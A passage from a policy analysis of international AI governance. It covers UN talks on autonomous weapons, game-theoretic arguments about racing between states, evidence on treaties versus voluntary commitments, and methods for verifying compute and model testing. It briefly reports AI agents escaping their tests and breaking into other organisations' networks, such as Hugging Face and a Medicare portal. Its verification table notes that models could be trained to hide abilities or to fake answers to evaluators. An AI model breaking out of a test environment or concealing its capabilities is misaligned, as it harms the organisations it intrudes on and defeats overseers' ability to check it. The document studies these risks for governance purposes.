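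UN talks and state-led declarations both have a poor record of shaping what states do. Klare reports that American forces used an AI system called Maven to help identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026. Because Maven supports human decisions, it would probably fall outside the CCW group's description of an autonomous weapon. Its use might also have met every measure in the Political Declaration, but other countries cannot check because the declaration gives them no right to see the tests. According to Klare, Pakistan's defence minister told the Security Council in September 2025 that one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous weapons against another for the first time in that May's conflict with India.

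Campaigners told the Associated Press that drones able to strike without human help have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widely used. Their limited use could reflect restraint, but unreliable technology and jammed signals are at least as likely to explain it. Changes inside armed forces, such as better training or a cancelled project, would be hard to see from outside, so a lack of visible effects does not prove that the talks and declarations had none.

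### Did consensus block binding rules?

The night of 20 November is strong evidence that the consensus rule blocked progress. A majority wanted to negotiate a protocol, but Russia and the United States did not, and the majority had to give way. The rule is especially harmful here because the two governments could have let the others write a protocol and then declined to join. Instead, they blocked a protocol that would not have bound them, probably because even a treaty they stayed out of would stigmatize the weapons and put pressure on their allies.

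But fewer governments support binding rules than voted for negotiations. The 163 states in the First Committee supported negotiations on "an instrument", which could be voluntary. JURIST reports that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. Majority voting would have started negotiations without settling how strict the result should be.

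Consensus also produced the September text, which Russia might have ignored if others had outvoted it. This matters to Japan for a practical reason. If only willing states were bound, its forces would face limits that those of North Korea, Russia and China would not. Løvold concludes that serious states must now pursue a treaty elsewhere. They did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but several major powers stayed out of both treaties.

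### Did voluntary texts fail when politics changed?

The United States endorsed the REAIM texts in The Hague and Seoul under Biden and refused the one in A Coruña under Trump. The number of endorsers fell by more than 40 per cent in the 17 months between the Seoul and A Coruña summits. Reuters reported at the time that strained relations between the United States and its European allies had made some delegations hesitate to sign.

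A change of government cannot be the whole explanation, because China dropped out between The Hague and Seoul with the same leader in power. Some states may also have refused the third text because it was more concrete than the others. If so, a treaty would face the same difficulty just as much, since more detailed promises usually get less support.

The change in American policy also hurt the UN route. The United States stopped supporting the General Assembly's resolution on military AI in 2025, but the resolution still gained eight supporters overall. The comparison with the summits is imperfect, because voting for a resolution is easier than endorsing 20 principles, but it suggests that a forum with regular votes and a permanent staff can survive the loss of its most powerful member better than a summit series can. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin found in *Artificial intelligence and international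 peace and security* that efforts on military AI grew in both breadth and depth during 2025, the year the United States turned against much of the UN's work.

### Would frontier AI go the same way?

Negotiations on frontier AI would face some of the same obstacles. The United States objected to global governance of AI in general, and Russia wants consensus on frontier AI too. If states negotiated a frontier AI convention under the CCW's rules, they should expect the same result. The General Assembly could instead open negotiations by majority vote, as it did on cybercrime. The voting rule set in the first resolution may matter more than anything in the draft treaty.

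Governments' interests differ more over military AI than over AI security. An army that deploys an autonomous weapon wants what the weapon does, and would lose an advantage to an enemy by giving it up. No government wants a company's AI agents to escape from a test and break into a hospital's systems. Governments can therefore accept duties to report incidents and keep a means of shutdown more easily than limits on weapons. They would resist limits on AI capability much as they resist limits on drones.

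Secrecy is less of a problem for rules on frontier AI than for rules on military AI, though still a significant one. Armed forces rarely let outsiders examine their weapons, whereas frontier developers already sell their models to the public, publish some test results and give independent evaluators limited access. A rule for frontier AI would also need the agreement of fewer governments than a rule for armed drones, which dozens of countries can build. But those governments would include the United States, which voted against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, and China, which abstained.

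Russia and the United States can argue that existing rules are enough for military AI because detailed humanitarian law already applies to every weapon. Frontier AI has no comparable body of international law, so the same claim would be harder to defend there, although national liability law partly applies.

The UN's separation of military from civilian AI may not last. The ICRC said in its 21 November statement that AI had shown the potential to operate beyond the control of its developers and users, and gave this as a reason to speed up work on a weapons treaty. The expert group meets again on 1 March 2027.

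## Do binding rules change behaviour more than voluntary commitments?

The talks on military AI have produced no binding rule, so they provide no evidence on whether one would change what armies do. Older treaties and the promises AI companies have already made are better evidence. Some agreements need a penalty to hold while others need only trust, depending on what a state would gain by breaking its word.

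### When trust is enough

Suppose two states each decide whether to restrain their AI developers or let them race. Each state gets 4 points if both restrain and 2 if both race. A state that restrains while the other races gets 0. The outcome depends on how many points a state gets by racing while the other restrains.

If a state gets 3 from racing alone, its best reply to restraint is restraint, which gives it 4. Its best reply to racing is still racing, which gives it 2 rather than 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If a state thinks the other will show restraint with probability p, restraint is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which is p + 2. Restraint is better when p is above two thirds. Dialogue can be enough here, because each state only has to be persuaded that the other will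 probably show restraint.

If racing alone pays 5, trust does not help. A state that is certain of its rival's restraint still gains 1 by racing, and a state that expects its rival to race should race too. Both end up with 2, although both would prefer 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty that every racing state is certain to pay can change the result:

| Penalty for racing | Racing when the other restrains (restraint pays 4) | Racing when the other races (restraint pays 0) | Best choice |
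|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 | Race, whatever the other does |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | Do what the other does |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | Restrain, whatever the other does |

Any penalty above 1 makes mutual restraint stable. Between 1 and 2, mutual racing is also stable, so the states still need some trust. Above 2, restraint is each state's best choice whatever other states do. If a state might escape detection, its expected penalty is proportionately lower.

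States can be penalised without a court. Losing access to a large market could hurt a state more than breaching a treaty that has no sanctions. If the two states face the same choice every year, each may also punish a breach by racing from then on. A state that breaks the deal would then get 5 once and 2 a year afterwards, instead of 4 every year. Keeping the deal is better if the state values each year at least a third as much as the year before. Informal deals between the United States and China could therefore last, unless one year of racing could win a lead the other could never overcome.

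States may be racing because they fear their rivals will not hold back, or because they would gain more by racing even if their rivals did. Mutual racing is stable in both cases, so the current race does not show which is true. The best evidence would be how one state responds when its rival holds back in a way that outsiders can confirm. If it slows down too, it probably gains more from mutual restraint than from racing alone. If it speeds up, trusting its rival to hold back will not be enough to stop it from racing.

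Governments' statements are weaker evidence, but they suggest that whether binding rules change behaviour more depends on the rule. Bessent's case for keeping an American technological lead sounds as if the United States would race even if China held back. Yet the United States and China agreed fairly easily to a channel for AI incidents, probably because neither expects to gain much by hiding an accident from the other.

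### What 224 studies found about treaties

In 2022, Steven Hoffman, a scholar of global health law, and his colleagues published a very broad test of whether treaties work, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Over ten years, the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. They then pooled the results of the 82 better-quality studies.

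Poirier and Hoffman summarised the findings for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Treaties on trade and finance had measurable intended effects, but those in the other five policy areas the team compared (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security) did not. Some results were perverse, with studies linking the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour and the GATT, the main post-war trade agreement, to less. Poirier and Hoffman suggested that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

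The team also examined four treaty design features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman gave financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples of enforcement. On this evidence, an AI convention that relied on national reports alone would probably change little.

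Two other findings are relevant to where states should negotiate. Treaties made through economic organisations such as the OECD and the World Trade Organization had measurable effects, while those made through UN agencies did not. Treaties also tended to have smaller effects when more states negotiated them, possibly because larger groups weaken the text to reach consensus. Both findings are weak evidence against a UN treaty on AI. Economic organisations mostly negotiate economic treaties, so the subject may explain their success better than the forum does.

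The timing of the effects, however, supports the case for voluntary commitments. Studies found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman took this as a sign that negotiating and signing influence governments more than the later legal duty does. If they are right, a voluntary declaration that ministers negotiate seriously might have much of the same effect. Alternatively, governments may change their laws shortly before they sign so that they already comply.

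### What the treaty review cannot show

The review measured what happened with a treaty against what would have happened without one. It did not compare treaties with voluntary texts on the same subject, which seriously limits its use in choosing between binding and voluntary rules.

States also choose which treaties to join, which makes a treaty's effect hard to measure. If the only countries to ratify an AI testing treaty were those that already tested their models, the treaty would look successful without having changed anything. Political scientists have debated this problem in the case of an International Monetary Fund rule. Members that accept the rule promise not to restrict payments for trade. Jana von Stein argued that much of the rule's apparent effect came from the kind of country that accepted it. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), a reply to her, agreed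 that the problem was real but disputed her statistics. It also argued that a treaty can attract states that are already willing to comply and still constrain what they do.

Environmental treaties had no measurable effect as a group, but the group includes the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade with countries that had not joined and is widely regarded as a success. Poirier and Hoffman themselves called for better and broader evidence.

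The World Health Organization has used both legal forms, which allows a rough comparison. In 2010 its members adopted a voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports that most of the well-placed people asked in four rich countries saw no significant change in policy or regulation as a direct result, either 11 months or four years after adoption. The organisation's tobacco convention is binding, and 80% of its parties passed new tobacco laws or strengthened old ones after ratifying, according to *The Legal Strength of International Health Instruments*. Some parties used the treaty to turn voluntary guidelines into law.

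This comparison favours binding rules, and the forum cannot explain the difference because both texts came from the same UN agency. But the subject might explain it, since rich countries short of nurses have a strong reason to keep recruiting them, whereas many governments already wanted to reduce smoking. A new law is also only a step towards changing behaviour.

### How well AI companies have kept their promises

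There is no treaty on frontier AI to test, but companies have made voluntary promises to governments since 2023, and researchers have assessed several sets of them.

| Promise | Organisations | Result | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies | Average 53%, from 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI) | Public evidence of action by the end of 2024 |
| Seoul commitment to publish a safety framework, 2024 | 20 companies | 12 had published one and eight had not by late 2025 | Publication only |
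| Content of the published frameworks | 12 companies | Median 18%, from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic) | Written commitments against standards from other high-risk industries |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting, first round, 2025 | Open to any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI | 25 reports | Participation only |

#### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They gave a company a point for each indicator that it had published enough evidence of meeting. The six highest scorers, all members of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, each reached at least 60%.

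The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. Secrecy may explain part of this result, because a company has good reason not to publish its defences. Some of the companies also barely develop models of their own. But outsiders could not tell a well-protected company from a careless one, because the White House had set up no way to monitor the promises.

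One point in favour of voluntary commitments is that AI companies' promises outlasted Biden's binding executive order on AI. Wang and colleagues noted that President Trump did not undo the promises when he revoked the order. However, it is unclear how much they still influenced anyone.

#### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments at the summit, and four more signed later. Publishing a safety framework was probably the easiest promise to keep, since it only required a document, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight companies that had not published one, including the Chinese signatories Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI.

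*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published documents on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A low score therefore does not mean that a company broke its Seoul promise. But the standard is not impossibly high, since a company that adopted the best practices found among its competitors would have scored 54%, three times the median.

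More worryingly, it would be hard to catch a company breaking its promise. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining the risks they would not tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also avoided firm commitments to major steps such as pausing development, using phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate". Some had weakened earlier commitments without clearly justifying the change.

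In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues reported that measures against loss of control were especially thin and that most companies described research they hoped to do. Within eight months, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. A better document might not have prevented the break-in, but the weakness was already known.

#### Reporting under the G7's Hiroshima process

The first reporting round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all took part. Tabassi, Tanner and Wirtschafter (2026) found that companies benefited from the exercise, but that the flexible format made their reports hard to compare and left it unclear who was supposed to use them.

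More than 50 organisations pledged to complete the simpler version that followed in May 2026. The OECD's list of pledges (2026) includes OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but also Paris's public transport operator and a preparatory school. Wider participation is welcome, but it is weak evidence about frontier AI. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of the world's 100 largest companies, found that the new form has no questions about which AI risks an organisation faces or which safeguard addresses which risk, so a company could complete it without naming any risks.

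None of these studies shows that the promises caused the companies' behaviour. A developer may test its models because customers expect it or its own staff insist. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show what they had changed because of it. No such reports exist for the White House commitments, so even the 53% average may overstate what the promises achieved.

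### A binding AI treaty that is not yet in force

The Council of Europe (2024) has gone furthest towards binding international rules on AI. It is an organisation of 46 European states and is separate from the EU. It opened its convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024, and states outside Europe that helped to negotiate the convention can also join. Like the WAICO agreement, the convention is a treaty that states made outside the UN.

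Each party must take measures to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In practice, it has to:

- identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI systems, and require testing before first use "where appropriate"
- give people ways to complain and seek a remedy when AI violates their rights
- consider whether to ban or suspend uses that are incompatible with human rights
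- set up an independent body to oversee compliance
- report to the other parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that

The convention has wide exemptions. Parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these activities must still respect international law. It does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

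Governments must address the risks from private companies' AI, but they can choose whether to apply the convention's principles to those companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles, while Ukraine chose other measures.

The Medicare intrusion shows how little of this would help with frontier AI security. OpenAI's model was internal, so the research exemption might have applied. Australia could have argued that a break-in at a health portal fell under the exception for harmful testing, but the files held no individual's medical data. If two parties disagreed, they would have to negotiate or find another peaceful method, because the convention gives no court or inspectorate the power to decide. On Abbott and colleagues' three dimensions, the convention is binding but imprecise, and it delegates almost no authority.

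The Council of Europe's AI convention does not bind anyone yet either. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada. Albania was the latest to sign, in June (Council of Europe, 2026). Türkiye is not on the list, although it is a Council of Europe member and its president wants an international AI convention.

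By early December 2026, 27 months after the convention opened for signature, only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member state. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. It was not yet in force in early December, and even if four more governments ratified at once, it could not take effect before April 2027.

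Supporters can reply that the convention's terms are mild and that the EU has already tied its ratification to a detailed law, the AI Act, through which it declared that it would apply the convention to companies. But the AI Act binds those companies anyway. The convention would add more in countries without such a law, and none of them has ratified it.

### From a promise in Seoul to a fine in California

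Some voluntary commitments, most clearly safety frameworks, have become binding through national law. Stelling and colleagues trace how two jurisdictions handled these frameworks after the Seoul summit.

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, whether or not they sign a voluntary code of practice. They can show that they comply by signing the code, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria.

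California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, went further with SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a framework, and the state can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Companies could previously ignore such commitments without legal penalty. The law also covers models that a company uses only internally.

Law also influences voluntary schemes. In *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, Hersey (2025) reported that companies said in their G7 reports that EU legislation had shaped how they govern AI.

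Making voluntary commitments legally binding in this way has weaknesses. A maximum fine of $1 million is trivial for a company with revenue in the billions, and it is still unclear what counts as a violation. Because the fine depends on what the company wrote in its own framework, developers have a reason to keep their frameworks vague. Legislators would do better to specify what a framework must contain, as the EU's code does. The law also does not cover the Chinese companies that signed in Seoul and published nothing, so they remain unbound unless a similar law elsewhere applies to them.

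Strict regulation also does not guarantee good practice by local companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked the French developer Mistral last on safety, although the EU has some of the strictest AI rules. The ranking does not fairly test those rules, because they also apply to American companies that offer their models in the EU.

### Which claims hold up

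Supporters of binding rules are right that companies keep only some of their promises when nobody monitors them. They have much less evidence that an international treaty would do better merely because it is binding. A convention without sanctions could affect a developer less than one well-enforced California statute. The case for a treaty is strongest when it includes a penalty that governments would actually use, such as a ban on selling untested models.

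Those who prefer voluntary commitments are right that they can work faster than treaties. While the Council of Europe waited for states to ratify its AI convention, California and the EU wrote into law the frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul. The commitments gave legislators a starting point, but the companies' record gives little reason to think that promises alone would have been enough. Voluntary commitments are least convincing for capability limits, because a company or state could gain a lot by secretly breaking them.

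Nobody has yet shown whether a binding rule on frontier AI changes conduct more than a voluntary one with the same content. Laws in California and the EU now make it possible to test this. Researchers could score the same developers again and compare their compliance on promises that these laws enforce and on promises that remain voluntary. If compliance improves only on the enforced promises, that would be much better evidence for binding rules than exists now.

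Governments can set up incident reporting before this question is settled. A voluntary agreement between them could be enough, but developers would need to be required to report by binding national law, because a company that admits an accident can lose customers.

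## Who could check that states and companies comply?

Fines and market bans deter nobody if breaches stay hidden, and nobody is responsible for finding breaches internationally in frontier AI. PassBlue (2026), a news site that covers the UN, pointed out in July that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work, and that countries have no shared system for reporting incidents across borders.

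### What there would be to check

The proposals contain four kinds of promise, and each needs different evidence.

| Promise | What a checker has to establish | How someone might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | The test took place, on the model customers received, with an acceptable result | Test a weaker version, or train the model to hide its abilities |
| Report serious incidents | Nobody left one out | Say nothing |
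| Declare or limit large training runs | The declarations are accurate and complete | Hide a data centre, or use a declared one for other work |
| Avoid a banned use, such as designing biological weapons | Nobody did it anywhere | Use a few chips in a secret laboratory |

Tests are the easiest to check, because an evaluator with a copy of the model can run them again. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that testing only the public product would miss models a company uses only internally, and that a dishonest developer might recognise the tester and fake the answers.

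Unreported incidents are harder to find. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls the World Health Organization's rules on sharing information a cautionary tale, because states have not reported consistently during major health emergencies. The victim of an intrusion may also fail to notice it, as the Medicare case showed. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a joint review after each incident, which could let investigators on both sides compare records. But a review cannot start until somebody reports or discovers the incident.

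Most research focuses on training runs, because a large run needs thousands of specialised chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes one approach based on a compute threshold, the amount of computation above which a breach becomes possible. Checkers must then account for all computing power above that amount.

Bans on particular uses are the hardest to check when the use needs little hardware or happens in secret. Harack and colleagues rated the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today, and judged that it would still be "limited" after five years of serious effort.

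### From declarations to whistleblowers

An early survey by Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, listed ten ways to detect unauthorised AI training or data centres. Five need little or no cooperation from the suspected state, three need its permission to enter a site, and two need special features in the chips. The survey described at least one way to evade each method, so a workable system would combine several.

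Checking usually starts with declarations. Companies and governments report in confidence which large groups of AI chips they own and what they used them for. Baker and colleagues divide the checker's work into four questions:

1. Did the declared work take place as described?
2. Did it follow the rules?
3. Did the declared data centres do any other large-scale work?
4. Are there data centres that nobody declared?

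Accredited evaluators could help with the first three. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing power between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the figures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company would log each computing job. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version could not verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They expect tougher auditing to limit the error to about 6%. In their example, a slowdown cuts the share of computing power spent on improving capabilities from 66% to 20%, which auditors could detect despite that error.

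Data-centre inspectors can compare chips' serial numbers with the declared list and look for tampering. They can also read activity logs, if the chips keep them. Without logs, inspectors can learn much more about what hardware is present than about what it has computed.

Chip accounting follows the hardware from the factory to the user. Few factories can make advanced chips, so inspectors could estimate output and compare it with customs records and declared stocks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a simple check in which customers abroad would have to return a chip at short notice. A customer who had smuggled the chip elsewhere would struggle to comply. The paper suggests using American export controls to test methods that wider agreements would need later.

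States can also monitor one another from outside. Satellites can detect the heat and cooling equipment of a large data centre, and its electricity use gives a rough estimate of how much computing it does. But neither shows whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A state could also hide the building underground or inside a power plant.

Whistleblowers can report on any of these matters, including software, which satellites cannot detect. The US financial regulator pays them 10 to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. Three people who exposed misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million, according to Wasil and colleagues. An authoritarian government could stop its engineers from contacting outsiders, so the survey also suggests regular in-person interviews. These would help only if the engineers could speak without fear for themselves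 or their families.

### What is ready and what needs research

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and identified six largely independent layers of verification. Three of them rely on people and are the closest to being ready for use: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. The other three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure physical signs of computing, such as power use. A determined state could probably get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

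Inspection needs the least preparation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centres as possible now, though they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding kind of audit, which adds destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that more physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so political will could make a strict agreement possible sooner.

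Harack and colleagues think engineers could design and install monitoring devices outside the chips after perhaps several months of focused work. New features inside the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign their products and customers would have to replace old ones. The researchers judged that rules on computing in data centres could not be verified in July 2025 but could be within five years if governments made a serious effort.

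The technical tools for checking compliance were not ready on 1 December 2026, as David (in Somerville), a blogger who disclaims expertise, wrote in his survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, also concludes that the mechanisms need more research and testing. Pausing training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites checking that they stayed shut. Better tools would let the same data centres keep serving customers. This matters for proposals such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which would restrict training while preserving access to current AI.

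Compliance is particularly hard to check when AI systems act as agents. The most promising designs let a checker examine a complete record of what happened inside a data centre. Harack and colleagues warn that these designs are not enough for AI systems that use outside tools such as the internet, because data can then enter and leave in ways that may be impossible to verify. In the incidents of summer 2026, agents got out of their tests and into other organisations' networks.

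### How likely does detection have to be?

Verification can deter cheating even if it misses some violations. Suppose a state gains G by cheating unnoticed and loses L if others catch it, and let p be the chance that they do. On average, cheating gains the state (1 − p)G − pL, so the state should expect to lose by cheating when p is greater than G/(G + L).

If G is 10 and L is 40, the chance of detection has to be higher than 10/50, or 20%. Several weak checks can achieve this together. Three independent checks that each have a 10% chance of detecting a violation will all miss it about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so the chance that at least one detects it is about 27%.

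The numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends on several assumptions:

- A penalty follows. If other states punish only half the violations they find, and the rest of the cheats keep their gains, the effective chance falls to under 14% and cheating pays again.
- All three checks cover the same violation. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat will choose the route with the weakest checks. If only one of the three can find a hidden data centre, the chance is 10%, and cheating there is worth 5 on average.
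- The checks really are independent. Three auditors who rely on the same forged log will all be wrong.
- A cheat who is caught loses the gain. A state might keep a model it had trained illegally, and p would then have to exceed G/L, or 25%.

The size of the gain matters most. If a secret training run could win a lasting lead worth 200, deterring it would require a more than 83% chance of detection. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) makes a related point about an agreement between countries to warn each other of large training runs: the country in front has no reason to accept monitoring if a large enough lead would be decisive.

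Governments also disagree about how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgements, because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

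### Nuclear, chemical and biological precedents

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | No standing inspectorate |
| On what authority | Agreements that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires of states without nuclear weapons | The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 | The 1972 convention provides for consultations and complaints to the UN Security Council |
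| Where it failed | Iraq before 1991, North Korea from 1993 | Syria after 2013 | The Soviet Union |

The IAEA tracks the nuclear material that states declare and checks their figures through visits, seals, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors in Iraq looked mainly at declared material and missed a secret weapons programme. Many states have since accepted wider inspections under an additional protocol. In North Korea, the agency did find discrepancies and reported the country to the Security Council in 1993, but the response was too weak to prevent North Korea from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006.

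An "IAEA for AI" would also have to inspect the laboratories of the leading AI powers, which most need checking. The IAEA itself does little inspection of the five recognised nuclear powers, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't oblige them to accept it.

The chemical weapons regime is a closer model for private companies, because OPCW inspectors routinely visit commercial plants, with stricter checks on the more dangerous chemicals. Any party can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another party, but none had done so by 2025. A government may hesitate to make an accusation it cannot prove, or fear a retaliatory demand. AI inspections would work better if some were random, because those would not require one government to accuse another.

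Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and inspectors oversaw the destruction of the stockpile it declared. International investigators later held the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack in April 2017. Russia vetoed an extension of their mandate that November, and the investigation ended. The convention's parties did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021.

The Soviet Union helped to launch the biological weapons treaty, then ran an enormous secret programme in breach of it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. The treaty still has no system for verifying compliance, and Trump's proposed AI verification system is meant to provide one.

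A ban on designing such weapons with AI would be somewhat easier to check than the original ban, but only for models that run on a developer's own servers. The developer can keep records of suspicious requests, and auditors can test whether its safeguards work. If a government laboratory ran its own model, no one else would have such records.

### A UN agency, national institutes or the two rivals

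A UN agency could recruit inspectors from many countries and give smaller states a say in how inspections work. Companies might also prefer one inspectorate to dozens. But the United States opposes such a body, and a new agency would need years to hire people whom AI companies also want. The IAEA mainly refers serious cases to the Security Council. If an AI agency did the same, the United States or China could veto penalties there, so the agency would need other penalties, such as loss of access to members' markets.

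National institutes already have some of the expertise needed to check compliance. The International Network could help them use comparable tests, but China is not a member. Harack and colleagues describe two ways to make national checking more credible. An international organisation could certify that each country's regulator applies the common rules, as happens in civil aviation, or countries could send experts to review one another, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do. The institution suggested in the Call for Control could organise either. Governments that want assurance will prefer direct inspection because it gives them better information, but governments being inspected will prefer their own regulators, who can keep the country's secrets from foreigners.

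The United States and China could also check each other. Checks between two countries can be very precise, but either country can end them. The New START treaty gave the United States and Russia 18 on-site inspections a year, with strict rules about what inspectors could count. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

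Daley outlines how it might work for AI. The two countries would declare training runs above an agreed size in advance, and national law would require laboratories and cloud companies to keep records that reveal tampering. A jointly governed secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories and ask for access if they did not match. Other countries that host chips would have to cooperate too. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* suggests that Australia could provide verification. A country in that position might host equipment that neither rival wants on the other's territory.

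These options can coexist because each suits a different kind of promise. National institutes, reviewed by their peers, are the best candidates for checking pre-release tests. Incident reports need a register open to every state, since any country may be a victim, and the UN could run one without inspectors. Only the United States and China can give each other enough access to verify limits on their largest training runs, even if a joint body does the checking.

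### Trade secrets and espionage

A frontier model's weights are worth billions, and an inspector could steal them or be hacked. Harack and colleagues propose a way to check a model without seeing it. While the developer trains the model, equipment in the data centre produces cryptographic commitments, which are short codes that can later show whether the data have been changed, without revealing them. The developer later sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected. That centre uses the codes to confirm that nobody has altered the data, runs the checker's secret tests on the data, and releases only the results. It then deletes the data.

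Some AI chips already have "confidential computing" features that support part of this. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute used these features to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. Baker and colleagues also expect that skilled attackers could break current versions, so companies are right to be wary. But developers also have reasons to want verification. In July, after people at leading laboratories signed a letter on slowing AI development, Fortune (2026) reported that no company can credibly slow down alone and that the laboratories want a neutral, government-backed way to check that their rivals have slowed too.

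Espionage is harder to prevent, because information that reassures a rival can also help it. Daley argues that better AI analysis worsens the problem by extracting more secrets from the same records. Hiding more of the records would leave more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of an agreement could use to demand further access.

Negotiators can reduce the problem, though not remove it, by agreeing to release only a pass or fail result and to keep AI data centres away from military sites. Armed forces will probably insist on exempting some of their computing. An agreement would then have to limit how many chips they could hold under the exemption, because otherwise a state could move its forbidden training to the exempt chips.

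### Falling compute needs and open-weight models

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed for a dangerous ability halved every year, a run that takes 8,000 chips today would take 1,000 in three years. A rule written for runs of several thousand chips would then miss it, and lowering the threshold would bring universities and ordinary businesses under inspection.

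Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably cannot keep a given AI ability out of reach forever. They see its purpose as monitoring the most advanced models so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before the abilities spread. If that took longer than expected, states could slow chip production. David Krueger, an AI researcher, went further. According to openparliament.ca, he told Canadian parliamentarians that chip production should end because this would be more robust than complicated technical checks. Closing a few factories would be easier to verify, but it would be extremely expensive for everyone who uses chips for harmless work and would not affect the chips already in use.

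Inspectors cannot fully police open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because checks designed for large data centres will not detect a small group removing the safeguards in private. Rules on these models therefore have to apply before release, when the developer still has the only copy and has probably just trained it in a large, visible data centre. Publication cannot be hidden, and any government can then test the model. If a country outside the agreement publishes a dangerous model, the members can only warn one another and strengthen their defences.

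## Must every state take part, and do parallel forums help or hinder?

How many states must take part depends on what they are promising to do. A country outside an agreement can undo much of it by letting a developer publish one dangerous model, which is a good reason to include every state. But companies in two countries build most frontier AI, and bringing 191 other governments into their talks would slow the talks while adding little frontier development for a deal to restrain.

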